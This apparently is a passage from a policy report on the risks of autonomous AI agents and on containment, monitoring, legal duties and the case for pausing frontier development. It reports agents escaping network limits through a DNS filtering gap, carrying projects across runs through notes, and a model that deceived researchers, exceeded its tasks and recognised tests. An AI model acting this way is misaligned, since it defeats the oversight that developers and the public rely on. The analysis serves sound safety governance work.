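Restricted release also works only for a while. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, vetted defenders have about that long to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a similar model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". That would be enough time to repair a widely used web browser, but probably not the old equipment in a power station. Restricted release does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

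### Limits on tools, permissions and run time

An agent without internet access cannot attack another company over the internet. After the July attack, OpenAI isolated the programs that run code written by its models, removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing permissions, and put more barriers between risky experiments and the internet. It also required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

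OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a company could therefore do about 17% less of that work (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2), a modest loss compared with stopping it altogether. Strict permissions can reduce an agent's usefulness much more, because an agent that has to ask before each step is no longer usefully autonomous.

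Capable agents may also find a way round the limits. OpenAI reports that on 20 September, after the August improvements, an agent that was supposed to look up information escaped its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human team received it three minutes later, whereas in July OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice its agents' internet access.

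Limits on run time are weaker than they look because a project can outlast any single run. The agents in the July attack kept their projects going by leaving notes for newer agents. To prevent this, operators would have to erase shared files and messages when they stop an agent, which would also make long, legitimate projects harder.

### Stronger security for weights

Protecting model weights makes both theft and self-exfiltration harder. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop most standard operations by the leading hacking institutions, but not the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic also recommends controls on a developer's own staff, including the chief executive. It has not promised to meet these recommendations unilaterally, though it has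 started ambitious research projects on security.

Such security slows down researchers who work with the weights every day, and it doesn't affect open-weight models or agents that misbehave inside the company's own network, as OpenAI's did in July. But it keeps a caught agent easy to shut down, because no copy is running elsewhere. That makes it one of the better investments against lasting escape, even though no successful self-exfiltration has come to light.

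### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold because of cybersecurity concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model for that reason. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in early September with stronger safeguards.

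GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and OpenAI expected it to be much better at working without help, but in late September the company decided not to launch it. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the decision as a delay and connects it to a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up.

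At about the same time, OpenAI paused training of its newest models, along with evaluations and other uses that involved tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was its second pause in three months. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public products kept running. OpenAI said it would not restart the run behind the DNS escape, even though training had already penalised such behaviour. It said it would instead begin a new run with more work on alignment.

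OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described how the company would resume frontier training with stronger defences. In November it let researchers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce begin assessments inside the company, as set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The same month it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra but showed more signs of recognising tests.

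A company under heavy commercial pressure gave up a finished product, which is evidence that restraint is possible. But the sacrifice was small, because customers waited only one or two months longer than planned for a better Astra, and two months is about half the current doubling time.

OpenAI's capability thresholds also seem to have played little part in the decision to hold back GPT-6 Astra's successor. Astra was already Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had released it with safeguards. The reported reasons for holding back the successor were about propensity rather than capability. A developer that relies on propensity has to trust propensity tests, which are the tests a model can most easily distort if it recognises that it is being tested.

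Outsiders cannot check the company's reasons either. After the August pause, some readers of OpenAI's announcement suspected that the company might start using "safety" as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. The embedded assessors could eventually confirm or dispel that suspicion if they are free to publish what they find.

### Legal duties in California and the EU

Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and handles legal duties in separate documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous capability and how it manages risks from internal use. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of those internal risks and report serious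 incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

SB 53 counts a model evading its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, but only if the harm exceeds a high level, and the Hugging Face attack fell well short of it. The law does not set capability thresholds or require anyone to pause. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in about that much every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was reportedly $6.7 billion.

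The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to assess four risks, including loss of control. The code also asks for a safety margin to cover uncertainty in the tests. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or about $800 million for a company with revenue of $6.7 billion a quarter. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act applies less clearly to a model used only inside an American company than to one offered in the EU.

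Under both systems, the developer largely decides where danger begins. That may be sensible while the science is so immature, but it means a company can comply fully with a threshold that is too high.

### The case for restraint

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in a 2026 essay that safety work takes time even when AI does most of it. If people run out of time at any stage, the next generation of AI could destroy them. Carlsmith says that someone who accepts that this might happen but rejects any slowdown is planning to die if it does. Carlsmith wants people to "build the brakes" so that they can slow down if the evidence gets worse.

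A company that is ahead of its rivals can slow down on its own by "burning a lead", which means using the extra time to work on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI reached about 70% on AISI's expert cybersecurity tasks at nearly the same time, so neither had much of a lead in that field. A company can also drop out of the race, but its rivals will continue to pose the risk.

Collective restraint avoids this problem if rivals can agree. Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

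Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by your country is worth 1, and a world led by your rival is worth *x*. Suppose also that a world in which neither side rushes is worth the average of the last two, (1 + *x*) ÷ 2. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *x*) ÷ 2. Holding back is then better whenever *x* is greater than 1/9, so your country would prefer to rush only if it considered a rival-led world almost as bad as extinction. But if the rival rushes, getting there first is worth 0.5 and letting the rival win is worth at most 0.4.

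Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and assuming that the other side will rush can lead it to do so. The argument fails if one side doubts the risk, because a government that puts the chance of extinction at 1% will want to rush whatever the other does.

Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about national regulation, and more so about international limits. Carlsmith thinks the law could reasonably bar a company from proceeding until a neutral third party had certified its safety case, much as regulators do for aircraft and nuclear power. International limits are harder because no world government exists to enforce them, and Carlsmith is not sure one would be desirable. Such limits could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian states an advantage. A badly run pause might also produce a backlash without making anyone safer, and a ban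 on all AI research would stop the safety research that the pause was meant to allow.

### Resilience, rivals and open-weight models

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen everything an agent might attack, which also protects people from careless companies and open-weight models. Nobody has to locate the danger point first, a major advantage over capability thresholds, which fail if the developer sets them in the wrong place.

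The case for resilience is weakest for lasting escape, because an agent may need only a few badly defended computers to survive. Resilience also takes time to build. If a hospital system needed three years to improve its defences, the time horizon would double ten times before the work was finished. A narrow window therefore requires both restraint and resilience, because some defences will be late without a delay, and a delay does little good unless people use it to improve their defences.

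Competition makes restraint harder. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy only models that were far enough from the relevant thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

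Anthropic now commits to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. A narrow window is most dangerous in a close race, but the policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay in a close race where one rival lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

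OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that agreement may be hard to reach. OpenAI also expects advanced hacking ability to spread soon beyond a few American companies. A pause by the leading companies will slow open-weight developers if they learn mainly by copying those companies, but they will use it to catch up if they make progress independently.

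### Choosing a policy without knowing the width

The best policy would be fairly clear if people knew how wide the window was.

| If the window is | Best policy | Cost of wrongly acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Release widely, learn from small failures and strengthen defences steadily | Agents become dangerous before the safeguards are ready |
| Narrow | Set low thresholds, monitor internal use, release in stages and prepare to pause | Useful products arrive late, and some defenders lack tools they could safely have used |
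| Absent | Keep people in charge of each important step, or do not build the agent until better safeguards exist | People lose most of the benefit of autonomous agents, and less careful rivals may take the lead |

A company can set different policies for different uses of the same model. It could sell an agent for bookkeeping without restriction and offer the model's hacking skills only to vetted security teams. This depends on safeguards that keep the two uses separate, which is much easier while the model runs only on the company's own servers than after the company has published the weights.

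The more a measure costs, the more evidence developers should have before adopting it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the larger of the two figures Karnofsky uses. A pause that costs $5 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. Monitoring that adds $200 million to a $1 billion computing bill is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than 0.2 points. Developers can therefore justify monitoring and isolation even if they think the window is probably wide, while a long pause requires stronger evidence that it is narrow. If the catastrophe would kill most of humanity, much smaller reductions in risk would justify both measures.

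The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily people can correct them. A company that holds a model back unnecessarily can release it later. It can also withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Publishing weights therefore calls for more confidence that the window is wide than any other form of release does.
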